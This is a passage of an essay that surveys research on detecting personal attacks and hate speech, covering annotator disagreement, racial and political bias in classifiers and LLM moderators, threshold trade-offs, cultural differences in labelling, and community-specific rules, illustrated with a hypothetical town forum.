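*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on harmful content, collects several definitions that use different criteria. The definition from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a widely used comment-scoring service called Perspective, is based on a remark's effect, and covers rude or disrespectful comments that drive people out of a conversation. A definition from Meta is based on the target's identity, and covers hostility over things like race, caste or serious illness. Jigsaw's definition would cover abuse of a councillor over her voting record, which Meta's would not, but it also lets the most easily offended people determine whether a blunt comment counts.

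In *Ex Machina*, the study that set the pattern for the later steps, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) looked for personal attacks on the discussion pages of the English Wikipedia. They asked paid annotators whether each comment contained "a personal attack or harassment". They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement, which was not necessarily the one closest to Wikipedia's policy. Annotators could mark an attack as quoted, but the study did not use that information. A comment that repeated an insult to complain about it may therefore have counted as an attack, which would disadvantage people who report abuse.

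At least ten people labelled each of 115,737 comments. To take part, they had to pass a test whose answers the researchers had chosen. This removed careless annotators, but it would also remove anyone whose idea of an attack was very different from the researchers'. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers knew little about their 4,053 annotators and warned that the Wikipedia community might define an attack differently.

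Developers then have to merge the ten labels, usually by majority vote. If seven annotators see an attack, the label is "attack" and the other three answers have no effect on it. This loses useful information if those three were the only ones who knew the commenter's dialect or recognised the joke. Wulczyn and colleagues also trained models on the share of annotators who saw an attack, which is 0.7 in this example. These models did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict. Their scores estimate the share of annotators who would object, instead of how likely a majority is to object.

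The classifiers learned from short runs of characters, which helps them detect misspelt swearing, and predicted the annotators' views about as well as a panel of three other annotators. They used only the text of the comment, which made them easy to reuse on other sites. But they could mistake joking insults between friends for personal attacks, since nothing in the text shows that the people are friends.

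The researchers set the threshold at 0.425, the score at which false positives and missed attacks were equal in number. This suited a study meant to count attacks, because the two kinds of error cancel out in the total. It would be a poor threshold for deleting comments. The false positive rate was only 0.34%, but fewer than 1% of ordinary Wikipedia comments were attacks. In 100,000 comments with about 900 attacks, the classifier would catch roughly 570 and wrongly flag about 340 acceptable comments, so 37% of its flags would be wrong.

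A site can delete a comment that scores too high, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists other options, such as holding the comment for review, adding a warning, or no longer recommending it. Some sites send a comment to a human only if its score is near the threshold. Jigsaw itself advises against full automation, but a site with little money may delete every comment that scores too high. The same false positive therefore harms a commenter more on a small forum than on a site with paid reviewers.

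### Five hard cases

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which labelled Reddit comments, gives one of the more explicit rules. Under this rule, vulgar insults, sarcasm, condescension, and accusations of stupidity, ignorance or faulty reasoning are personal attacks, and so is a rude comment that doesn't engage with the comment it answers.

The annotator spent about six seconds on each comment and agreed with one of the researchers on 96 of 100 test comments, but most of those comments were plainly harmless. The study's chance-corrected agreement of 0.69 implies that the two agreed that about five were attacks and disagreed about four others.

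The table applies three definitions to five comments that residents might post. The verdicts are based on one reading of each definition, and other readers could reasonably disagree.

| Comment | Aimed at the person, not at what they said or did | 2023 Reddit rule | Jigsaw: rude enough to drive people away |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your argument is stupid" | No | Probably | Probably |
| "You are lying", when it is true | No | Probably | Depends on the reader |
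| "Marvellous work, councillor, it's only flooded twice" | No | Yes | Probably not |
| "The planning officer can't read a flood map" | Unclear | Yes | Depends on the reader |
| A slur, as a greeting between members of the group it targets | No | Depends on the annotator | Depends on the reader |

Under the Reddit rule, even "that's a straw man" is a personal attack, because it accuses someone of a fallacy. Pointing out bad reasoning is a large part of arguing, so this rule restricts anyone who argues directly. The first definition allows such criticism, but it also allows many unpleasant comments about people's arguments.

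None of the three definitions makes an exception for true accusations. Whether the councillor lied depends on the traffic figures, which an annotator can't check in six seconds and which aren't in a classifier's input. An agent with a search tool could look them up, but its verdict would depend on which sources it treats as reliable. Hiding every such accusation would protect honest officials from false charges, but it would also benefit dishonest ones.

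A sarcastic comment may contain no hostile words, so a classifier that relies on word patterns will probably miss it. Fluent writers can then insult people freely, while the system hides comments that express the same sentiment crudely.

The remark about the flood map questions the officer's competence, which residents have good reason to discuss. The same words about a neighbour not involved in the decision would be much harder to defend. The Reddit rule does not distinguish between the two cases, and a system given only the comment may lack information about who holds office.

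Some groups have reclaimed slurs that remain offensive when outsiders use them, so the correct label for a comment can depend on who wrote it. To account for this, a system needs to be given the author's group or infer it, but many systems ignore it.

### What the 2019 studies found

Two studies in 2019 showed that this could affect a whole group of speakers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in the dialect, a score of 95%.

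Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on two popular collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier wrongly called 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9% of those in English associated with white users. The second wrongly called 26% of the tweets in the first group abusive, against 4.5% in the second. The tweets in the first collection came from a search for words on a list of hate terms, so even the inoffensive ones probably contained many disputed words. On a broader sample of tweets the gap was smaller, but the classifier still gave tweets in African American English twice the average probability of being offensive.

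Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern with five datasets. One of their classifiers marked as offensive 17% of tweets in language associated with black users and 6.5% of those in language associated with white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the rates may include correct flags as well as false positives, and some of the difference could be real. The gap usually narrowed, but did not close, when the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same disputed word.

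The labels were at least part of the cause. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. Among annotators who were first told the tweet's dialect, the figure was 33%. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, a line of information about the author changed the labels, which would have changed any classifier trained on them.

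### What has replaced those classifiers

With the general language models that companies now offer, and the moderation services built on them, an operator can describe the rule in a prompt instead of collecting labels. These models can also make finer distinctions than older ones. In *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), GPT-4.1 identified whom each political comment attacked, such as a leader, that leader's supporters or the media. Its overlap with human labels was 0.72, where 1 means that both always named the same targets.

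Using a language model without labelled comments doesn't remove the influence of annotators, because their verdicts also shape language models in training. If the prompt says only "remove personal attacks", the model uses whatever idea of an attack it learned in training. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews studies in which models often disagree markedly about the same content, and concludes that they share no single, stable notion of hate speech.

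Most of the newer evidence concerns hate speech or "toxicity", which only partly overlap with personal attacks. "The councillor is a crook" attacks a person but isn't hate speech, so the error rates below may not apply exactly to personal attacks.

### False alarms about topics and groups

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, judged the bare comment "Yes you are." to be toxic.

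To find out why, they asked three models to imagine who had written a short comment, and in what situation. The imagined scenes leaned more towards politics for comments that a model had wrongly flagged than for those it had correctly passed. GPT-4 Turbo's scenes for the wrongly flagged comments also leaned strongly towards debates and conspiracy theories. These scenes don't necessarily show how a model reached its verdict, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They added an opening line to each of 5,000 acceptable comments. The line placed the comment in a discussion and pointed to a topic, a party or nothing in particular.

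Compared with the neutral line, the Republican wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's false positive rate by 1.2 percentage points and the Democratic wording raised it by 0.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 1.1 and 0.2 points. For GPT-4 Turbo, they were 0.16 and zero, a difference that may be due to chance. These effects are small, at most a dozen extra false positives per 1,000 acceptable comments, and the models are old. But the errors would still add up on a site with millions of political comments, and most of them would occur in discussions that mention one party.

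Mentioning a minority can have a much larger effect. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one test of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service marked 385 as toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) also found that services wrongly blocked speech about identity groups more often than other speech, but the reasons varied by group. The services tended to flag writing about disability as a health or self-harm risk and writing about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful, so a fix for one group may not help another.

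Information about the speaker can also affect the verdict. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four language models reversed some of their verdicts when signs of the speaker's ethnicity were added, either stated outright or implied by dialect. The 2019 problem has evidently persisted despite the change in technology.

### The same sentence in seven systems

Switching from one moderation service to another may change the verdicts considerably. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for the moderation service of the French company Mistral.

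Comparing scores between systems somewhat overstates their disagreement, because they don't use a common scale. A 0.5 from one may mean the same as a 0.7 from another. Comparing two groups within each system avoids most of that problem. For the same hateful sentences, OpenAI's moderation service gave an average score of 0.81 when the target was "Christians" and 0.42 when it was "woke people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 0.64 and 0.54, and Mistral's service gave 0.97 and 0.94. So the systems differ in how much they protect each group. One possible reason is that many hate speech policies cover religion but not political opinion, though the systems' makers publish too little about their thresholds and criteria to confirm this.

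The systems also differed on sentences that pair a slur with praise, in the form "All [slur] are great people". With slurs against black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, while those of OpenAI's service stayed below 0.15. Claude's approach would catch a bigot who adds a compliment, but would probably also silence people who use a reclaimed word about themselves. OpenAI's would let both kinds of comment through. An operator choosing between the systems is most likely unaware of this trade-off.

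### Giving the moderator a political persona

The system prompt can shift these judgements, as it did with ratings of news outlets. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing each of 200,000 invented characters. For each model, they picked 400 characters with the most extreme answers and had the model moderate text or memes in each role.

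Accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% on average with one. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier study of hateful memes by three of the same researchers, also found that political personas made little difference. But average accuracy can stay the same while errors shift from one political side to the other. The newer study therefore included 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. The table shows the share of these posts that two of the models flagged.

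| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% |

The small model was stricter when assigned a left-wing role, whoever the target was. The large Llama model and Qwen2.5-32B were stricter about attacks on the side they were assigned. Three models are too few to show that size caused the difference, but a more capable model may well be better at imitating a partisan, including a partisan's double standards.

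The characters were deliberately extreme, and operators are unlikely to tell a moderator to be an extremist. But a milder version of the effect could occur by accident, for instance if the owner of a conservative group tells the agent to "moderate like one of us". *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) also found that personality types with no stated politics changed hate speech labels, so some of the change may come from role-play in general, though that wouldn't explain why the large models' leniency followed party lines.

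### Are attacks on the left and the right judged alike?

Finding out how a model treats the two sides by default requires a test with matched cases, because a persona test compares the model in two roles. Rozado (2023) ran a matched test on OpenAI's moderation system in *Danger in the Machine*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. The system was more likely to flag the same negative comment when it was about liberals rather than conservatives, or Democrats rather than Republicans.

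That was in early 2023, and later results don't point consistently in one direction. In Civelli and colleagues' figures, the large Llama model, averaged across its left and right personas, flagged 57% of attacks on Democrats and 62% on Republicans, but 60% on liberals and 58% on conservatives. The posts in that study differed in content, whereas Fasching and Lelkes used matched sentences. Praise for "commies" scored below 0.035 on average, while the same praise for "alt-right members" scored 0.96 with Mistral's service and zero with GPT-4o. People on the left and right will dispute whether communists and the alt-right are a fair pair.

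Critics often point instead to one side's higher rate of removals, but this is weaker evidence because the two sides may not post the same things. *F*** You Biden* (2026) measured the toxicity of political posts on X during an election period and found a median of 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones. If that difference were real and extended to the most toxic posts, even an even-handed system would remove somewhat more Republican posts. But a toxicity score depends on someone's standard for what counts as toxic, so defenders of the system can't treat the difference as neutral evidence either.

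None of these studies swaps the party of a person named in an ordinary personal attack, which is the case that matters most to the forum. An operator could run that test in an afternoon by swapping "Labour councillor" and "Conservative councillor" in a few hundred comments.

### One threshold for two groups

Suppose the forum's agent hides every comment that scores above 0.7, whoever wrote it. Two groups of residents, A and B, each post 1,000 comments, including 50 real attacks. The agent's false positive rate is 2% for group A and 6% for group B, and it catches 40 of the 50 attacks from each group.

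| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments | 950 | 950 |
| Acceptable comments hidden | 19 | 57 |
| Attacks hidden | 40 | 40 |
| Share of hidden comments that were acceptable | 32% | 59% |

The threshold is the same for everyone, but group B loses three times as many acceptable comments, and more than half of the group B comments the agent hides are acceptable. This happens because the model gives group B's harmless comments higher scores, as Perspective did with "I saw his ass yesterday". Fasching and Lelkes found the same pattern in commercial products. OpenAI's service appeared to flag everything above 0.40 and Mistral's everything above 0.629, regardless of the group mentioned, but the scores varied by group.

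The owner could raise the threshold for group B to 0.85. Suppose this cuts the group's false positive rate to 2%, which keeps 38 acceptable comments from being hidden but lets through 12 more attacks. If residents mostly argue with people in their own group, most victims of those attacks will also belong to group B. Lowering group A's threshold until its false positive rate also reached 6% would make the two rates equal, but only by hiding 38 more of group A's acceptable comments. It would catch some more attacks but would not reduce group B's false positives.

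Separate thresholds also require information about which group each resident belongs to. Most forums don't collect this, and guessing it from people's writing would introduce new errors, and many residents would resent it. The agent would also hide a sentence written by one resident while allowing the same sentence written by another, so the owner would be replacing one kind of bias with another.

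Correcting the scores avoids this conflict. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while reducing its reliance on signs of African American English, in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. False positives on the dialect fell substantially, with little loss of overall accuracy. The method works only if developers already know which group is at risk and have examples of its language.

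Sometimes the threshold is badly set. On one set of implicit hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective scored a hateful comment higher than a harmless one 83% of the time. Yet at the threshold they used, it missed 75% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful comments.

The forum could also automatically hide only comments above 0.85 and have a volunteer read those between 0.7 and 0.85. In group B, the volunteer would read 50 comments, of which 38 are acceptable and 12 are attacks. The rule applies to everyone, so the agent needn't guess anybody's group. The automatic step would hide 19 of group B's acceptable comments instead of 57, which is still more than group A would lose. Whether the other 38 stayed up would depend on how well the volunteer understood them.

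## How the line between attack and acceptable speech moves between communities

How well the volunteer understands a comment depends partly on who the volunteer is. Suppose a woman from one of the fairground families asks the council to keep the field free, and a neighbour replies, "We'll be locking our sheds, then." Many fairground people would hear an old accusation of theft aimed at her, while most other residents would hear a feeble joke. Say that 80% of the fairground community sees an attack, compared with 30% of everyone else.

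Suppose 80% of fairground people and 30% of other annotators see the comment as an attack. If fairground people make up a share m of the annotators, the share of the pool that sees an attack is 0.8m + 0.3(1 − m), or 0.3 + 0.5m. When they are 10% of the pool, 35% of annotators see an attack, so a majority vote labels the comment "acceptable". When they are half the pool, 55% see an attack, and the vote labels the same comment "attack". The label changes when they pass 40% of the pool, which a small minority never will if the pool mirrors the town.

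Few projects have every annotator rate every comment, so a comment's label also depends on which annotators happen to rate it. The last column below gives the probability that a majority of five randomly chosen annotators would label the comment an attack.

| Members in the pool | Share who see an attack | Label from the whole pool | Chance that a panel of five says "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Acceptable | 16% |
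| 10% | 35% | Acceptable | 24% |
| 50% | 55% | Attack | 59% |
| All | 80% | Attack | 94% |

Even with a pool split equally between the two groups, about four panels in ten would call the comment acceptable. Real studies also contain both a difference between groups and a lot of noise, and separating the two takes some care.

### Members of the group and outsiders

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, started from 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups that often face online abuse in the United States: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders, drawn from 828 US residents, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. The researchers counted anything above 3 as toxic. Members' and outsiders' labels differed on 27.5% of posts in the full dataset.

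Overall, outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group a post was about saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Adding members to a pool of raters can therefore make a comment either more or less likely to be judged harmful.

The 27.5% is only partly an effect of membership. Each side had three raters, and chance-corrected agreement among raters was only moderate (0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group), so two panels from the same group would also have disagreed on many posts. The question also favoured members, because outsiders had to guess how a post would affect somebody else. The members' advantage would have been less obvious if the researchers had asked whether a post broke a rule against insults.

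Suvarna and colleagues then had GPT-4o write a conversation around each post, with one comment before it and one after, in both a harmful and a benign version. For instance, one post claims that all Asians love kung fu films. In a benign version, it follows a question about whether that is true, and someone replies that the films are great. The researchers discarded the poor conversations and kept 4,302 posts with added context, which brought the dataset to 6,822.

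Context changed many verdicts. When it did, posts about Muslims, women and Black people tended to go from acceptable to toxic, while posts about the other five groups tended to go the other way. With context, disagreement between the two sides fell for posts about Asian and Black people and rose for posts about the other six groups. The conversations were invented and three comments long, so they may influence readers more obviously than a real thread would.

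The table shows how often several systems matched the ingroup labels on 669 test posts and on the part of the test with added conversation.

| System | All test posts | Posts with conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training on these labels | 64.3% | 59.2% |
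| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on ingroup labels | 75.2% | 74.5% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic. If the test has the same mix, a system that labelled every post non-toxic would score around 60%, slightly better than Perspective did.

Most of the improvement in the last row came from training on human labels for this kind of post. The choice between ingroup and outsider labels made a difference of about three points. The same Llama model reached 72.3% when the researchers trained it on outsiders' labels and 74.9% with both sets merged. The 0.3-point difference between ingroup and merged labels amounts to two posts out of 669. The ingroup version also had an advantage because the test's correct answers were ingroup labels too, so the last row doesn't prove that ingroup labels make better detectors.

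### Five countries, one language

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how 1,061 people from Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts as hate or not. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority view became that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. One post used a British slur for Travellers, and every country except Australia labelled it as hate.

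That figure sounds dramatic, but five panels have to coincide to reach it. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by shuffling the annotators. They repeatedly drew two mixed panels of five from the 25 people who had judged each post, and found that such panels agreed on about 81% of posts. Panels from two different countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have turned up between any two panels of five people. (Mixed panels already contain some of the national differences, so two panels from one country would probably agree a little more than 81% of the time.)

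Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries. Australia and the UK agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than the mixed panels did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. The mixed panels' results varied by less than a point from one shuffle to the next, so a gap of seven points isn't due to chance.

The two pairs of countries that agreed least both include Singapore, which could be a result of how annotators were recruited. The researchers used Prolific for Australia, the UK and South Africa, another platform for the United States and a third for Singapore. Singaporeans may judge hate speech differently, or the third platform may attract a different sort of person. British and American annotators agreed well despite being recruited on different platforms, so changing platform doesn't always produce a gap, but the data can't rule out that it did for Singapore.

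Two of the researchers reviewed 400 of the disputed posts to find out why people disagreed. Sarcasm came up most often, followed by personal bias on divisive topics and then swearing. Some disagreements are errors, such as missing a sarcastic joke about another country's politics, and others reflect different values, such as how bad a swear word is. A country's label mixes the two, though explaining the joke would resolve only the errors.

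GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. Singaporeans also agreed less among themselves, which makes their majority harder to predict. But the gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed (95.3% against 87.1%). When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", the model's match with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. An operator who wants to adapt an agent by naming the country in the prompt should first test whether that works, though newer models may respond better.

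### How much do cultural values explain?

Country is a crude stand-in for culture, and people in different countries also differ in age, sex and ethnicity. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tried to separate the effects of culture from those of demographics. They screened 1,062 papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. The datasets include AI images and chatbot conversations as well as text.

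The team placed each rater in a cultural zone using a map based on the World Values Survey. The map arranges countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from valuing survival to valuing self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, adding a rater's zone to their age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity improved predictions of their ratings.

The improvement was small, accounting on average for under 5% of the differences between raters that demographics left unexplained, and for about 1% in the data from Lee and colleagues. But the statistical model gives each zone only one figure for how strict its raters are overall, so it would show no difference between two cultures that were equally strict about different things.

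A second measure looks for those cases. Saakyan and colleagues split the map into four quadrants and searched for items that raters from exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. From the votes, they first estimate the probability H that most people in a quadrant would object. The score for that quadrant is then

S = H × the product of (1 − H) over the other quadrants

and an item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5. One such item is a post that calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting for being slow to change. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to it, and all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. That gives a score of about 0.98.

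Roughly 10% of items passed the test in most of the datasets, including Lee and colleagues', but the threshold is low. Suppose three out of three raters in one quadrant object and one out of three in another. H is 0.94 for the first quadrant and 0.31 for the second, so S is 0.94 × 0.69, or about 0.64, and the item counts as culturally sensitive because of a difference of two votes. Raising the threshold to 0.7 excludes cases like this and lowers the overall rate to about 3%. The true share of items that divide cultures cleanly probably depends a lot on what people post, but on this evidence it is a minority.

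For those items, an operator can't yet use a model in place of the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to predict each quadrant's verdict and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as its raters. On the dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, none consistently did better than labelling everything unsafe. Trained models were more useful for choosing which items to send to a wider range of people.

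### Insults that outsiders don't recognise

For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked minorities in Bangladesh what hurt them, whereas the studies above all began with posts selected by researchers or keyword searches. They studied insensitive speech, meaning remarks that aren't openly hateful but dismiss or misrepresent a community's beliefs and way of life. Eleven Hindus and eleven Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous minority, spent a month in private online groups sharing and explaining examples. They produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

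One post came from a Muslim user who mocked people for going to temples to guard the idols, and offered to come along if the idols needed breaking. Some contributors used scripture to explain the place of idols in Hindu worship, while others pointed out that they had seen other religions use symbols too. Another post told people who wanted the army out of the hills, where most Chakma live, that they didn't even know how little they knew. GPT-4 judged this post neither hurtful nor insensitive, but called it dismissive or condescending when it could look up the contributors' explanations. An expert from the Indigenous community thought the second answer was more accurate because the first left out what people there had lived through under a military presence.

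This shows that a model can use an explanation it is given, but not that it would recognise a new insult, because the researchers tested it on examples from the same collection it used for reference. They also didn't test it on harmless remarks, so nobody knows how many the system would wrongly criticise. The explanations covered only what contributors had thought to mention. In one screenshot, the model identified an offensive term for ethnic minorities but did not mention an obscenity aimed at Indigenous women, with or without the explanations.

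Fifteen people then chose the most useful feedback from versions in which the model acted as a teacher, a mediator, a judge or another role. Their choices differed by ethnicity (p = 0.01) but not detectably by religion (p = 0.60). With so few people, the result for religion is very weak evidence that it makes no difference.

Language complicates this further. Das and colleagues put everything into Bengali, including text that software had extracted from screenshots, so the collection contains nothing in the Chakma language. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what translation can leave out. A student from Indonesia and another from Germany read 16 Korean comments in English and matched the Korean annotators' labels 56% of the time, with "I don't know" counted as a miss. They judged a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" offensive, but the Korean annotators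 had found it acceptable. Koreans widely condemn the people who helped Japan's colonial rule.

Three readers from outside Korea later judged 12 comments twice, first without help and then with notes on the cultural background that GPT-4o had compiled from web searches. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%. Some of that gain may come from reading the comments a second time, and 12 comments is a very small sample. The test also doesn't show whether the readers' mistakes came from bad translation or from not knowing the background. Giving the English versions to bilingual Koreans would separate the two. If they still reached the original verdicts, the translation was good and the outside readers lacked only the background.

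### The rules of a particular forum

What counts as an attack also depends on a forum's own rules. On the Reddit group r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. *GASTON* (2026) notes that a backhanded compliment breaks the "Be Kind" rule in a group for people with body dysmorphia, who are distressed about how they look. A model that doesn't know these rules will remove insults that people asked for and leave up compliments that hurt them.

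Android Authority (2026) reported in August that Reddit had tested a system called Rules Hub in over 700 communities. It uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rule, and moderators choose whether it flags or removes suspected violations. According to The Next Web (2026), Rules Hub and related tools will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, an older Reddit system that looks mainly for keywords.

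*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can apply a group's rules when it has them. It uses 13,371 comments that moderators had publicly marked as breaking a rule, each paired with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no such response. The comments come from 1,989 Reddit groups with 2,885 rules between them. The model received the group's full rules and had to pick the one that a comment broke, or answer that it broke none. GPT-5.2 was right 57.6% of the time, while always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%.

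GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 43% of the violations and wrongly accused 27% of the acceptable comments. If 20 in every 1,000 comments on a forum broke a rule, a model with those rates would name the right rule for about 9 of them and falsely accuse about 268 acceptable comments. It would probably do better on a real forum, because Kachwala and colleagues deliberately used unpopular comments from the same threads as the violations for their acceptable examples, and these are harder to clear than an average comment. Some of these examples may also have broken a rule without a moderator noticing.

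The scoring is also harsh when a model chooses a different rule from the moderator's. In a Santa Monica group, a commenter told someone defending a hotel against its critics that they must work for the hotel's owner, whom the commenter also called a right-wing "a-hole". The moderator cited the group's rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, which forbids personal attacks. The test counts this as an error, though the comment would be removed under either rule.

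GPT-5.2 did best on civility rules, at 69%, and fell below 50% on rules about relevance, evidence and low effort. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models have learned widely shared rules but perform poorly on local ones. The results for civility and self-promotion, the two most common types, fit that explanation, but across all rule types, how common a rule was had only a weak relationship to how well models applied it. Some of the errors may come from the data, since the researchers matched comments from 2023 and earlier to the rules in force in November 2025. For the forum, the civility score is encouraging, though what counts as civility on most of Reddit may be close to the model's default anyway.

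A community's written rules don't contain its whole standard for acceptable speech. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared what Reddit moderators had removed and found that communities tolerate similar content to different degrees, often by criteria they haven't published. Past decisions might supply what the rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this with Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They gave each model the rules alone, and then the rules with the five most similar past cases from the same community. With the added cases, Jev generally got better at picking the right rule. For Laya, the cases often changed how readily it found a violation without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments.

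Training on moderators' decisions looks more dependable. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and To (2026) trained models on rules and decisions from Reddit and from Lemmy, a smaller network of forums. The models outperformed earlier methods and also worked on groups and rules that weren't in the training data, which matters for a town forum with few past cases.

Knowing what a group forbids is different from knowing what it likes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell the most upvoted comments from the rest, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit groups. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the best prompted model scored 0.62 and the best model trained on each group's votes scored 0.74. Preferring less toxic comments scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so a group may enjoy a rude comment.

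They also report that models with a basic prompt missed over 80% of the valued comments, but the set-up inflates this figure. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the group's top 5%, while half of the test comments were. A model that took the 5% literally would select too few comments and miss most of the valued ones.

### Differences within a culture, and abuse in its name

Critics can object that phrases like "what Hindus find offensive" treat millions of people who disagree with one another as if they shared one view. The evidence largely supports them about the disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement among annotators from the same country ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Singapore's label for a post might reflect a vote of three to two. An expert who reviewed *Mod-Guide* pointed out that some schools of Hinduism reject idols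 in worship. Most of that study's Hindu contributors came from underprivileged castes, which Das and colleagues saw as a counterweight to upper-caste readings of the religion. Different contributors might have led to different explanations.

Categories can be even cruder than nations. The "Latin America" zone on the values map includes the Philippines.

Differences between groups can matter even when most of the variation is within them. In the example of the locked sheds, a pool with equal numbers of fairground people and others splits 55 to 45. The variance of a yes-or-no vote is the share of yes votes times the share of no votes, so the total is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Within the two groups it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, an average of 0.185, so about three quarters of the variation is inside the groups. Group membership explains only the other quarter, yet it moves the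 share who see an attack by 50 points and decides the label. Reporting only that quarter could therefore mislead readers about how much the choice of labellers matters.

The second part of the objection, which is more serious for the people being attacked, is that a standard based on what a community accepts will allow abuse if the community does. *GASTON* describes this happening with a model that learns each group's norms from its discussions. In r/TumblrInAction, a group known for extreme attacks on progressives, the model accepted hateful comments because they resembled everything else there. Reddit later banned the group for breaking its hate speech policy. A community's norms can also fail its own members, for instance if the men who run a group see nothing wrong with how it talks about women.

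The usual approach is to set minimum rules that apply everywhere and let communities add their own. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* describes such a system, in which a group can be stricter than the minimum but not laxer. There is some evidence that communities want minimum rules anyway. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced the rules of Reddit groups from 2011 to 2023 and found that the most common type of group adopted a basic rule against harassment early on and rarely moved away from it.

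Agreeing on a rule's wording is easier than agreeing on what breaks it, though. Lee and colleagues' annotators all read the same definition of hate speech, with examples, before labelling, but the labels still differed between countries on nearly half of the posts. A floor probably works best when it names specific acts, such as threatening someone or publishing their address, because these leave less to interpretation than "harassment" does. The remark about the sheds neither threatens anyone nor publishes an address, so the forum's owner would still have to decide whose reading of it to follow.

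## What counts as constructive feedback

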